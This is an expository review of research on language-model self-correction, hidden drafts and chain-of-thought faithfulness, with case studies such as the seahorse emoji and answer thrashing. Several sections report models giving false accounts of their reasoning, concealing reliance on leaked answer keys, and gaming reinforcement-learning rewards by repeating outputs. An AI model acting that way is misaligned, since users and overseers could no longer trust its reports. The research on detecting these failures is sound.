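*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) defines backtracking as returning from the current state of a problem to an earlier one. The argument for it is that, as the paper notes, the chance of getting every step right falls quickly as steps accumulate. With a 95% chance of getting each step right, a 20-step solution is free of errors only 36% of the time. But backtracking uses tokens, and a system could use the same computation for several fresh attempts.

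Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared backtracking within one long answer with making many separate attempts. They tested both methods on hard Sudoku and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained small models from scratch, some to backtrack, using the full record of a search program, including its dead ends, and others using only correct solutions. At test time, the models trained only on correct solutions made many separate attempts, and a checker looked for a correct one among them. With equal computation, the backtracking models did worse on CountDown and better on Sudoku.

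The quality of the example searches explains much of the difference. The search program solved only 57% of the CountDown problems in the training data, and the models copied its inefficient searches. Making the models larger didn't help. On Sudoku, the program solved nearly every puzzle, so the models had more to learn from it. Qin and colleagues also found that the backtracking models wrote down steps they could have worked out internally. When the researchers left one step of each search out of the training text, the CountDown backtracking model did about as well as the one trained on solutions alone.

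The comparison favours separate attempts in one respect, because a program can check a finished puzzle instantly, while checking a politician's birthplace requires looking it up. Chatbot users also usually get one answer rather than the best of 64.

The result changed after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. The CountDown backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of test problems, more than the search program it had learned from, without training on any new problems. The other model's first-attempt accuracy also rose greatly, to just over 40%, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones added little.

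*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, treating reasoning as a search for a path through a network of points. A model trained only on the shortest paths never sees a dead end, so it may not learn how to back out of one, and its search time can grow exponentially. A model rewarded when its own attempts succeed runs into dead ends and learns to back out of them efficiently. In the theory, another model can then learn this skill by imitating the rewarded model's attempts, so imitation fails only when the examples contain no dead ends.

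Imitation has been less reliable in practice. *S²R* (2025) uses examples of failed and corrected solutions only to start the behaviour, then improves it with reinforcement learning, because it argues that imitation alone typically fails to teach valid self-correction. Reinforcement learning can also fail if a model finds an easier way to earn the reward. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), models write code to reproduce a chart and then get a second turn to improve it, but under one training scheme the model repeated its first output in 63% of cases. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that small models rarely revise their first program, and that an established reinforcement learning method for self-correction failed when applied to one of them.

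### Detection or only the phrases

A model trained on corrections could learn to use phrases like "Wait" without learning to recognize errors. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked for this in eight reasoning models, using 3,427 attempts at mathematics problems from each. They located every point at which a model reached a possible answer and checked whether the next one differed. More than 90% of these reconsiderations confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

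Even a few points can matter on a hard problem. The method also misses any correction that a model makes before it reaches its first answer, when a wrong step takes the least work to fix. Still, models reconsidered more often on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what an efficient checker would do. For Qwen3 8B, Kang and colleagues built a system that stopped the reasoning after one or three answers, depending on the question. It used 24.5% fewer tokens and lost 2.9 points of accuracy.

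In a training experiment, they fine-tuned two ordinary models on solutions to the same 6,000 problems and varied the share of solutions that contained a real correction from none to all. If such examples teach correction, models trained on a larger share of them should be more likely to follow a wrong answer with a right one.

| Share of training solutions with a real correction | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong answer followed by a right one | Qwen 2.5 7B: wrong answer followed by a right one |
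|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Kang and colleagues found that training on solutions with more rechecking raised accuracy by about four points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. They suggest that the rechecking shows the model several ways to solve a problem. Some of the gain that Ye and colleagues found could also have come from better first answers, because their accuracy figures don't separate problems the model corrected by going back from problems it got right the first time.

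*Illusions of reflection* (2025) gives a clearer case of models using the language of self-correction without detecting their errors. Models had to write new items for a reasoning test, then reflect on their failures and try again. They improved, but in 85% of the attempts after reflection they repeated the same kind of failure. In one attempt, OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying existing test items while choosing one to copy. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the others did.

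Training seems more likely to teach a model to detect errors if it also shows the model what to leave alone, as Yang and Jia's fine-tuning did. In the reset study, Zhang and colleagues included pairs of responses in which the better one kept a sound opening. Llama reset on only 0.2% of the safety prompts after training to imitate resets, but on 50% after training on the pairs, and it still almost never reset in ordinary conversation. It discarded some harmless openings to the safety prompts, so its detection was imperfect, but it had learned to do more than repeat a phrase. Yao's editor also had to leave its correct tokens alone, and it ended up making fewer edits and getting more answers right.

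## Reasoning before answering, in the open or in a hidden draft

Training a model to correct itself addresses errors it has already written. A model that reasons first, either visibly or in a hidden draft, may avoid starting its answer with an error. Hiding the reasoning doesn't change how the model uses it to compute what comes next, so experiments on visible reasoning also provide some evidence about hidden drafts, although many models that write hidden drafts have been specially trained to do so.

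### Changing only the order

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had three models solve the same problems twice, once with the reasoning first and once with the answer first. When it had to answer first, Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary autoregressive model, lost up to two thirds of its accuracy and got only about 23% of school-level word problems right. This fits the snowballing study, in which models committed to "Yes" or "No" before working through the problem.

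LLaDA, a diffusion model of similar size, got about 55% of the word problems right in either order. It can write the answer first and still work it out last, because at each step it commits to the tokens it is most confident about, wherever they appear in the text. On a set of arithmetic problems, it settled the answer to a simple sum at about step 10 of 256, and the answer to the hardest formula at about step 203. Even after this delay, only one of its answers to the hardest formula was right. The third model, Dream, is a diffusion model derived from an autoregressive one. It lost up to about 46% of its accuracy, so a diffusion design alone doesn't protect a model from this loss.

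People often have good reasons to want the answer first. Business writers put the conclusion before the arguments, and a program that reads a model's output may require the answer in a field before the reasons. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, encountered the problem in an interview-coaching product. The test question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

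Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, got this right in all 100 trials when a ten-line prompt told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result. The product's own prompt included the same instruction among more than 60 lines, one of which was "Lead with specifics". With that prompt, the model was right in none of 20 trials for one user profile and in 6 of 20 for another. In a separate trial, it opened with "Short answer: Walk." and ended by telling the user to drive, without acknowledging the change.

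Jo blames the order, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways. With the first profile, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. The model missed this requirement in those trials, and reasoning after the answer did not reveal it.

The effect of order also varies between models and tasks. On questions about images, *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that the model LLaVA was especially sensitive to whether the reasons or the answer came first. Without further training, output with the reasons first was also harder for software to read. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that reasoning first helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions,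 direct answers were almost as accurate unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

Reasoning can make results worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* looked at tasks on which people do worse when they think aloud. On one of them, the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was 36.3% lower than that of GPT-4o answering directly. These are two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

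Asking a model to show its working adds little if it already reasons in a hidden draft. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that telling reasoning models to think step by step brought marginal gains and took 20% to 80% more time. Models without reasoning training improved slightly on average, but their answers became more variable.

### The cost of waiting

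If a model writes *N* tokens before its answer at a speed of *v* tokens a second, the reader waits

$$t = \frac{N}{v}$$

seconds for the answer to start. A draft of 2,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second therefore costs the reader 20 seconds. The table compares the three orders for a problem that needs this much reasoning.

| Order | Conclusion appears after | What the reader sees before it |
|---|---|---|
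| Answer, then explanation | Under a second | Nothing |
| Visible working, then answer | 20 seconds | About 1,500 words of working |
| Hidden draft, then answer | 20 seconds | Nothing, or a summary |

Reading a model's visible reasoning can take much longer than waiting for the model to write it. Reading 1,500 words takes six minutes at 250 words a minute, although a reader can skip to the end.

Whether a draft is worth a 20-second wait depends on how much the reasoning helps. Suppose a draft lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to 5%, and a wrong answer wastes *H* seconds of the reader's time. The draft then saves 0.15 × *H* seconds on average, which exceeds 20 when *H* is more than about 133. A wrong answer to a trivia question may waste less than that, while a faulty formula in a spreadsheet could waste hours. If the draft lowers the chance of error by only one percentage point,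 *H* has to exceed 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it makes sense for a model to draft a calculation but not an answer it can give equally well from memory.

People may mind the wait less than designers fear. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and a chatbot whose answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. About 80% of the 20-second group noticed a delay, compared with about a quarter of the 2-second group. The length of the wait had no measurable effect on how many questions people asked. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive. Someone who needs a quick fact might be less patient.

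The same experiment also showed that a delay can make an answer seem more thoughtful than it is. People rated the answers 6.1 out of 7 for thoughtfulness after the longer waits and 5.8 after 2 seconds, although GPT-4o wrote the answers in every group and the software only delayed showing them. About 31% of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

Text on the screen during the wait can have a similar effect. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues had a chatbot show a short "thinking" statement for five seconds before it gave advice on a personal problem. Some statements promised expert guidance and others emotional support, while a control group saw none. The chatbot generated its advice from the same instructions in every group. People described the chatbot that promised expertise as trustworthy and competent, and the one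 that promised support as warm. The statements contained no working, so they gave people no reason to think the advice was right.

### How a reasoning model revisits its steps

DeepSeek-R1 shows users its full reasoning trace, so researchers can examine what it does before it answers. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 traces in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* and found a regular structure. R1 restates the problem, breaks it into parts and reaches a first answer. It then goes back, often several times, to question an assumption or try another method before settling on a final answer.

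Many of these returns repeat earlier checks. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and R1 has to find the total. It gets 3, then checks three times what "half that much" refers to, and gets 3 every time. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination, and they found more of it on harder mathematics problems.

Going back over earlier work can also replace certainty with confusion. In another problem, the task is to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. Rotations count as the same seating. R1 treats the three as one block, which leaves six units to arrange around the table in 5! = 120 ways. It multiplies this by the 3! = 6 orders within the block and gets 720, which is correct.

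R1 then tries another method. It fixes Pierre's seat, puts Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and gets 2 × 120 = 240. This misses the seatings in which Pierre is at the left or right end of the group. Each end adds another 240, which brings the total back to 720. R1 keeps comparing the two figures without finding the missing seatings. It returns to 240 in its 13th cycle of reasoning and reaches a third figure, 480, in its 20th.

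R1 was most accurate on each problem when its reasoning fell within a certain range of lengths, and its accuracy dropped substantially beyond that range. A long trace may be a symptom of trouble as well as a cause, so cutting every trace short would not necessarily help. R1 also comments on its own confidence, but it often reopens steps it has just called certain. Marjanović and colleagues therefore doubt that it monitors its progress as a person would. Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reconsiderations confirm the previous answer, which supports this doubt.

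### Corrections missing from the trace

A model can also recover from an error in its reasoning without mentioning it. Yee, Li and colleagues studied this in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). They changed a number in a correct solution that a model had written and let the model continue. They then sorted the recoveries by hand, separating those in which the model mentioned the error from those in which it did not.

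All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. The larger error led to more open recoveries and fewer silent ones in GPT-4, but mainly to more silent ones in the other two models. GPT-4 recovered most often when the right number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number had already appeared twice. These differences in the earlier text affected its open recoveries more than its silent ones. Yee and colleagues conclude that open and silent recoveries come from different mechanisms.

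When the researchers told the models to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes", open corrections became more common in all three and silent ones generally less common, while the total number of recoveries changed little. The shift was not statistically clear for GPT-4, but the results suggest that an instruction can make a model point out errors it would otherwise have fixed without comment.

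*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses such silent corrections in a broader argument against treating a trace as an explanation. It describes a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model wrongly calculates the longest side as 16 cm. Later, without correcting the 16 or showing a new calculation, it uses the correct length of 13 cm and gets the right perimeter, 30 cm. Anyone who followed the written steps would get 33 cm.

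The triangle example illustrates what a model may do and is not a recorded answer. For real cases, Barez and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors and a study of ordinary prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), the second of these, is weak support because the version published in 2026 reports negative results for silent corrections, except where the model had probably seen the problem in training.

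This agrees with Phan and colleagues, who found that silent correction was common with planted errors but rare with natural ones. There is little evidence so far that models often silently correct their own errors inside a trace.

### Whether a trace explains the answer

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. Barez and colleagues break this down into four conditions:

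- **Causal relevance:** each step matters to the result. If the model would reach the same answer with the step reversed, the step explains nothing.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the stated reasoning, and not from something else, such as a hint in the prompt.
- **Completeness:** the trace mentions every important cause.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

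The reasoning in the triangle example fails on relevance, completeness and soundness, since the 16 isn't used in the final sum and the trace never shows where the 13 came from. A reader can at least see that something is wrong, because the two lengths conflict. The problem is harder to notice when a trace reads smoothly but omits the real reason for the answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such traces without planting errors or hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and asked each of 15 leading models every question ten times. A model should say yes to one question in a pair and no to the other. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model mostly gave the same answer to both and leaned towards that answer on similar questions.

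In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and said no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have said yes, but it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents and again said no. Each argument looks reasonable when read without the other.

The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Reasoning models did well on this test, but it detects only one kind of unfaithfulness. It also doesn't establish the cause, because a change of wording may lead the model to recall different facts.

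Arcuschin and colleagues also found correct answers accompanied by false claims about how the model reached them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, was given a problem from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in which it had to find every whole number *n* for which an equation has solutions. It tried one example with *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The trace contains no such examination. The conclusion was correct, but a reader would have thought the model had proved it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports further cases on ordinary prompts, including traces that omit important parts of a decision.

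A trace is therefore better evidence against an answer than for it. A visible gap, like the missing examination, gives the reader reason to doubt the answer, but a trace without one may still leave out whatever decided the answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning rely on traces to explain what a model does. They still recommend using traces for communication and for monitoring models, as long as someone also tests whether the traces are faithful.

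### What the reader of the answer doesn't see

A hidden draft spares the reader twenty cycles of argument about a round table, but it also hides that the model had three candidate answers. If the answer is only "720", the reader can't tell whether the model found the flaw in the other method or just stopped.

More drafting may also make a model less likely to say that it doesn't know. In the study of opposite questions, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a limit of 1,024 thinking tokens, at least one of its ten answers was not a clear yes or no on 27.1% of the questions. With a limit of 64,000, the figure was 6.5%. The longer drafts may have properly settled some of these questions, but Arcuschin and colleagues found others on which the model declined to answer for lack of information under the short limit and invented reasons for an answer under the long one.

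Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much of what models write in a draft is missing from the answer. Twelve open reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model followed the hint to a wrong answer.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
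|---|---|
| Draft and answer | 32.4% |
| Draft only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models varied widely. Qwen3.5 27B mentioned the hint only in its draft in 19.6% of cases, and Step 3.5 Flash did so in 94.7%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. Models were more open about a professor's opinion, which they mentioned in both the draft and the answer in 58.8% of cases, than about information from an improper source.

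Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, and some, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear for other reasons. Drafts are also much longer than answers, so they are more likely to contain a keyword, and a short answer has to omit most of the draft. The figures do not show that the models hid anything on purpose, and Young suggests that training on final answers alone may be the cause. An answer still misleads the reader if it presents a borrowed opinion as the result of reasoning.

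### Errors that appear after the draft

A correct draft does not guarantee a correct answer, because the model still has to write the answer token by token. It might settle on 1.5 mg in the draft and then write 15 mg. Some models also do new reasoning while writing the answer.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested how closely six open models follow their drafts. They altered the conclusion at the end of a draft, then had the model answer both immediately and after writing an explanation. On hard science questions, the two answers differed in about 30% of cases for four of the models, about half for the smallest model, and 16% for QwQ 32B. On simpler factual questions, they differed in 5% to 22% of cases, depending on the model.

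In one example, a draft about Tunisia ended by choosing option B (39%). QwQ 32B gave B when it answered immediately, but when it wrote an explanation first, it chose A (24%) and dismissed 39% as inconsistent with the data. It did not mention that the draft had chosen B.

These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the conclusions and a model may be right to depart from them. The experiment does show that a model can overturn its draft when it writes the answer, which can introduce an error as well as remove one. Developers who check only the draft would miss errors introduced this way. Another, stranger failure is answer thrashing, in which a model switches back and forth between two answers.

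Once a wrong figure is in the answer, the draft no longer helps the reader. The model can't change what it has already written, so it should openly retract the figure. If the draft contains the right figure, the model can compare the answer with it.

### What the final answer should include

To pass the honesty tests, an answer must not leave a false impression. The round-table problem shows what this requires when a draft has changed its mind. Suppose the draft moves from 720 to 240 and back to 720. It could end in three ways:

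- The model finds that the method behind 240 missed two of Pierre's three possible positions. The doubt is gone, so the answer can give 720 and the reasoning for it.
- The model chooses 720 because the block method seems more standard, but cannot explain the 240. The answer should give 720 and say that another method gave a different result that the model couldn't reconcile with it.
- The model finds that the figure depends on how one reads the question, for instance on whether rotations count as different seatings. The answer should state the reading it adopted, because a reader who meant the other one needs a different number.

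The model should also give the real basis for its answer. If it chose an option because the user's professor favoured it, it should say so, since the user might otherwise take the answer as independent support for the professor's opinion. If the user has already seen an earlier conclusion, in a summary of the draft or in a response that began before the thinking ended, the model should say that its conclusion has changed, because the user may have relied on the earlier one.

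One can object that an answer shouldn't mention changes of mind during the reasoning. Reasoning models often recheck steps that are plainly right, as R1 did with the robe. If every "Wait" led to a warning, readers would see doubts about 2 + 1 and soon ignore warnings altogether. A trace may also misdescribe how the model reached its answer, so a report based on it could be inaccurate too. On this view, the model should state how likely its answer is to be right, without describing how it got there.

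This is a good argument against counting hesitations, but it doesn't justify leaving out an unresolved conflict, which is a fact about the working rather than about how hesitant the model sounds. Reporting that two methods gave 720 and 240 shows the reader what to check, unlike a bare statement of 80% confidence. Anyone with access to the draft can also verify the conflict, even if other parts of the draft are unfaithful.

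Others would show the reader the whole draft instead. That would suit someone checking a proof, and a product could offer it on request. But most readers would struggle to find the one doubt that mattered among 1,500 words of abandoned attempts.

It is harder to decide whether the model should mention a change of mind that it considers settled. If answers that follow such a change are wrong 15% of the time, and other answers 5% of the time, the change is useful for the reader to know about even when the model is confident by the end of the draft. If the two rates are the same, mentioning it would only waste the reader's time. Developers can measure these rates on questions with known answers, separately for each model and kind of task, and set the model's habits accordingly.

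## Corrections seen in real use and in training records

In most experiments so far, researchers planted the error or chose questions that models tend to get wrong. Users' published conversations and companies' training records contain errors that nobody planted. Some of these conversations and records show a model noticing its error within a few words, correcting it and then making it again, which is easy to miss when only the final answer is checked.

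### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that gives every character and emoji a number, has no seahorse emoji. On 6 September 2025, a user of X posted a conversation in which ChatGPT got this wrong. People then tried the question on other chatbots, and the post led to a small public test, SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*.

When asked about a seahorse emoji, the model typically says, wrongly, that one exists, prints a different emoji, corrects itself and tries again. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* quotes a reply in which ChatGPT presents a unicorn as the official seahorse emoji, continues "oops, no wait, that's unicorn" and then suggests a dragon. In another user's conversation, ChatGPT went through hundreds of emojis.

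Tangermann blames the model's tendency to please the user. That tendency could help explain the opening "Yes", but not why the model prints a unicorn or why it immediately rejects the unicorn.

Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, gave a more detailed explanation in a 2025 post, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* In a passage that duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes, Vogel suggests that models may have learned the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists from the many people who wrongly remember one, or may have inferred it because so many other sea creatures have an emoji.

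The rest of the explanation concerns the step that prints the symbol. The network's last layer compares the final hidden state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z_i = u_i \cdot h, \qquad P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $u_i$ is the vector for token $i$, and $z_i$ is that token's score. The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results, so a token scores highly when its vector resembles the state. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* describes the state for a seahorse emoji as roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji", and credits the explanation to Brian Huang.

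Suppose a state has only three entries, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and the model has set all three to 1.

| Token | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The word "horse" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seahorse emoji, if there were one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The seahorse would score highest, but the vocabulary doesn't contain it, so the horse and the fish tie for the highest score. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the model prints something even when the best match is poor. Real states have thousands of entries, and an emoji may take several tokens, in which case the model makes this comparison for each token.

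Vogel's evidence came from the logit lens, which applies the last layer to the states of earlier layers to see which token each would produce. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that Vogel found the late layers build something like "seahorse + emoji". Once the model has printed a horse instead, it can't remove it. At the next step, the model reads the horse like any other token and can detect that it isn't a seahorse.

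A model that opens its answer with "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji" makes a false statement about Unicode, and it needs no special token to avoid doing so. Google's AI Mode told Tangermann that there is no such emoji and that many people falsely remember one. A model that gets this fact right never has to print the symbol. Spicker overlooks this opening error in concluding that the model's knowledge of the world is correct, that only its output fails, and that more factual training would therefore not help.

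The false belief also explains why correcting the symbol doesn't help. When a model writes "no, that's a unicorn", it withdraws the unicorn but still assumes that a right symbol exists. The next attempt starts from the same assumption and fails again because the vocabulary has no such symbol. Being able to delete the unicorn wouldn't end the search either, because the model would still have to give up the claim that the emoji exists.

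### How the replies end

SeahorseBench asked six models the question ten times each and published a few randomly chosen replies. The table compares six of those replies with one from Claude Sonnet 4 that Tangermann reported. All seven begin by saying that the seahorse emoji exists.

| Model | What it does next | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, first reply | Rejects a unicorn, a horse and an octopus | No such emoji |
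| Kimi K2, second reply | Offers the same horse more than a dozen times | The emoji exists |
| Kimi K2, third reply | Rejects three symbols, offers a fourth, then writes "Just kidding" | No standard emoji, but an invented substitute |
| Qwen3 Max | Rejects five symbols, writes "I'm messing with you!" and offers more | No such emoji |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Changes its position without admitting the error | No such emoji |
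| gpt-oss-20b | Prints a seal and never corrects it | The emoji exists |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rejects a unicorn and a wave, then apologizes | The emoji exists |

Kimi's first reply comes closest to openly retracting its answer. It calls each symbol wrong, then states in bold that there is no official seahorse emoji. It doesn't explicitly say that its "Yes" was wrong, but the reply is only a few lines long, so a reader can hardly miss the change.

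Kimi's second reply uses far more of the language of correction but corrects nothing. It introduces the same horse as the "Final answer", the "Correction", the "Truth" and the "Final, final answer", and rejects it almost every time. The text stops mid-sentence, apparently at a length limit. The models with a self-correction blind spot failed to act on an error until a word such as "Wait" prompted them. Kimi supplies its own "Wait" and correctly identifies the horse, but has no better answer to replace it with.

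The two jokes are disguised errors, since nothing in either reply suggests that the model had planned the wrong symbols. False claims continue after both jokes. In the SeahorseBench reply, Kimi follows "Just kidding" with the claim that a 2023 update added a seahorse, made by joining a merman to another symbol. Qwen3 Max offers another horse and then a list of four animals before it reaches the right answer. It then adds as "good news" that a proposal may lead to a seahorse in a future version, but the proposal Vogel mentions failed in 2018.

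Claude Sonnet 4's apology was also unreliable. After rejecting two symbols, the model apologized and said it doesn't display emojis reliably, then insisted that there is "definitely a seahorse emoji". This repeated the original false claim and gave the user a misleading account of what went wrong. Rejecting the symbols and apologizing both look like honest correction, so a reader might trust the final claim more.

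An answer can look even more convincing when the model never detects its error. In one run, gpt-oss-20b produced a neat table for the nonexistent seahorse emoji, with a Unicode number, a release year and descriptions of how it looks on Apple, Google and Microsoft devices. In another, its output read like a reasoning trace that had ended up in the reply. The output kept repeating the question of whether the dolphin was the seahorse, and included the line "I'm going insane." Hiding that text would have spared the user a tedious read, but the model had not reached the answer there.

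These transcripts show that each ending occurs but give little evidence of how often. A second model graded each reply on questions such as whether it insisted more than once and whether it concluded that the emoji does not exist. None of the questions covered whether the reply admitted its first error, so the scores can't distinguish replies that openly retracted the error from those that changed their answer without acknowledging it. The same model's replies can also vary a great deal between runs. Qwen 2.5 7B answered correctly from the start in one SeahorseBench run, but in another it said the emoji exists and didn't correct itself.

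### Newer models and a famous question

Models have disagreed about the seahorse emoji since then, but little evidence has been published on newer models. In *AI Roundtable Debate*, the software company Opper has several models vote on a question. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote there that standard Unicode has no dedicated seahorse, but voted to "present" one because the user had asked for it. The only other choice was labelled as not being an option, so the vote is a poor guide to what the model would write in a normal chat. In a separate Opper vote on whether the emoji exists, OpenAI's o3 correctly voted no. GPT-5 voted yes and gave the code point U+1F99F, which belongs to the mosquito.

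The question has also become a worse test over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, eight months after the seahorse replies spread. If Opus 5 or a later model answers "No", its training data may have included the joke. It would then have learned one fact about Unicode, and might still loop on some other symbol that people wrongly remember. A fair test of correction would need an example that hasn't been in the news.

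### Computing 24 and writing 48

A model can get stuck in the same way even when the right token exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes answer thrashing in a number of training transcripts, where the model switched back and forth between two answers. Anthropic had also seen this in Claude Opus 4.5.

In the published example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. Its working arrives at

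$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$$

and multiplying both sides by −2 gives *S* = 24. The model works this out several times, but when it states the answer, it writes 48. It notices and tries again, with the same result. "I keep writing 48 by accident," it writes, and later, "I think a demon has possessed me." It switches between the two numbers several more times and then predicts that it will type 48 in its response.

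The final text repeats the last step correctly, gets *S* = 24, and states on the next line that the area is 48 cm². Someone who sees only this text finds an unexplained contradiction, and someone who copies the boxed result gets the wrong number. The reasoning trace clearly shows that the model had detected the error and spent dozens of words openly retracting it, but this did not help the reader of the answer.

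The cause was a wrong answer key for this problem in the reinforcement learning data, so the model earned more reward for 48 than for 24. According to Anthropic, the model memorized 48, and this memory then competed with its correct calculation.

Two methods of looking inside the network support this. Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. The graph linked the written "48" to a feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal states in words, to a token in the problem statement. The oracle produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

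An oracle's descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic reports this analysis for only one transcript. But the two methods' results agree with each other and with a labelling error that Anthropic could check independently. The results also indicate that the "48" originated before the first line of working. The arithmetic was already right, so doing it more carefully would not have helped.

The seahorse and triangle cases differ in what blocks the correction. In the seahorse case, no correct symbol exists for the model to print. In the triangle case, the model can write 24, and does so repeatedly, but can't keep to it in its final answer. The model detects the error quickly in both cases, and detection is the step that most training for self-correction tries to improve.

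Anthropic also looked for features that were active during these episodes. A feature representing self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping, was active in many of them. Another feature, representing panic and anxiety, can't be used to detect thrashing because it was also active in many long traces without any outburst, and Anthropic estimates that it was genuinely active in about 0.5% of training episodes.

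### How rare thrashing is

Anthropic did not see this distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and does not expect to see it much outside training. That is plausible, because the model is unlikely to have memorized a wrong answer to a user's triangle problem. But the statement covers only visible thrashing, so it leaves out cases where a model has memorized the wrong area, 48, and gives it to the user without any sign of struggle.

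Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the behaviour occurred in roughly one in 10,000 of that model's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. This implies a rate of around one in 3,000 for Opus 4.6.

By that time, Anthropic had also revised its explanation. Wrong labels do not account for every case, because Mythos Preview sometimes thrashed over ordinary patterns such as variable names. The company now suspects that memorizing any sequence can cause thrashing, whether or not the sequence is an answer. This makes it a little more likely that users could encounter the problem, since common code patterns appear in real work as well as in training.

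In most of the episodes, unlike the triangle problem, Mythos Preview recovered and gave the right response in the text meant for the user. Occasionally it gave up and returned something empty, such as an empty list. That is still a failure, but a reader is less likely to rely on an empty list than on a wrong answer stated confidently, like the 48.

Anthropic averaged the model's internal states over 40 examples and compared them with its representations of emotions. The representations of "stubborn" and "outraged" grew stronger when the model first wrote the wrong thing, stayed strong while it struggled, and weakened when it recovered. Whatever these representations are, their timing suggests that the network detects the error as soon as it appears. However, Yang and Jia found that in typical unretracted answers, the internal state after a wrong answer resembled the state after a right one.

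A model can also keep changing its answer because a question has two defensible answers. In one training transcript, Claude Opus 5 switched between 1/3 and 2/5 on a probability problem, changing its mind 30 times before committing to an answer. It had found two ways to read the problem and couldn't choose between them; it wasn't being pulled away from its own conclusion by a memorized number. An answer that gave both readings would have helped a user more than further reconsideration.

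This sort of indecision is much more common than thrashing in training. Anthropic estimated the share of episodes in which the model committed to an answer and then reversed itself at least ten times. The share never exceeded 4% during Opus 5's training, but it passed 10% early in the training of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Even a few percent is hundreds of times the estimate for thrashing in Mythos Preview, although the models and methods differ.

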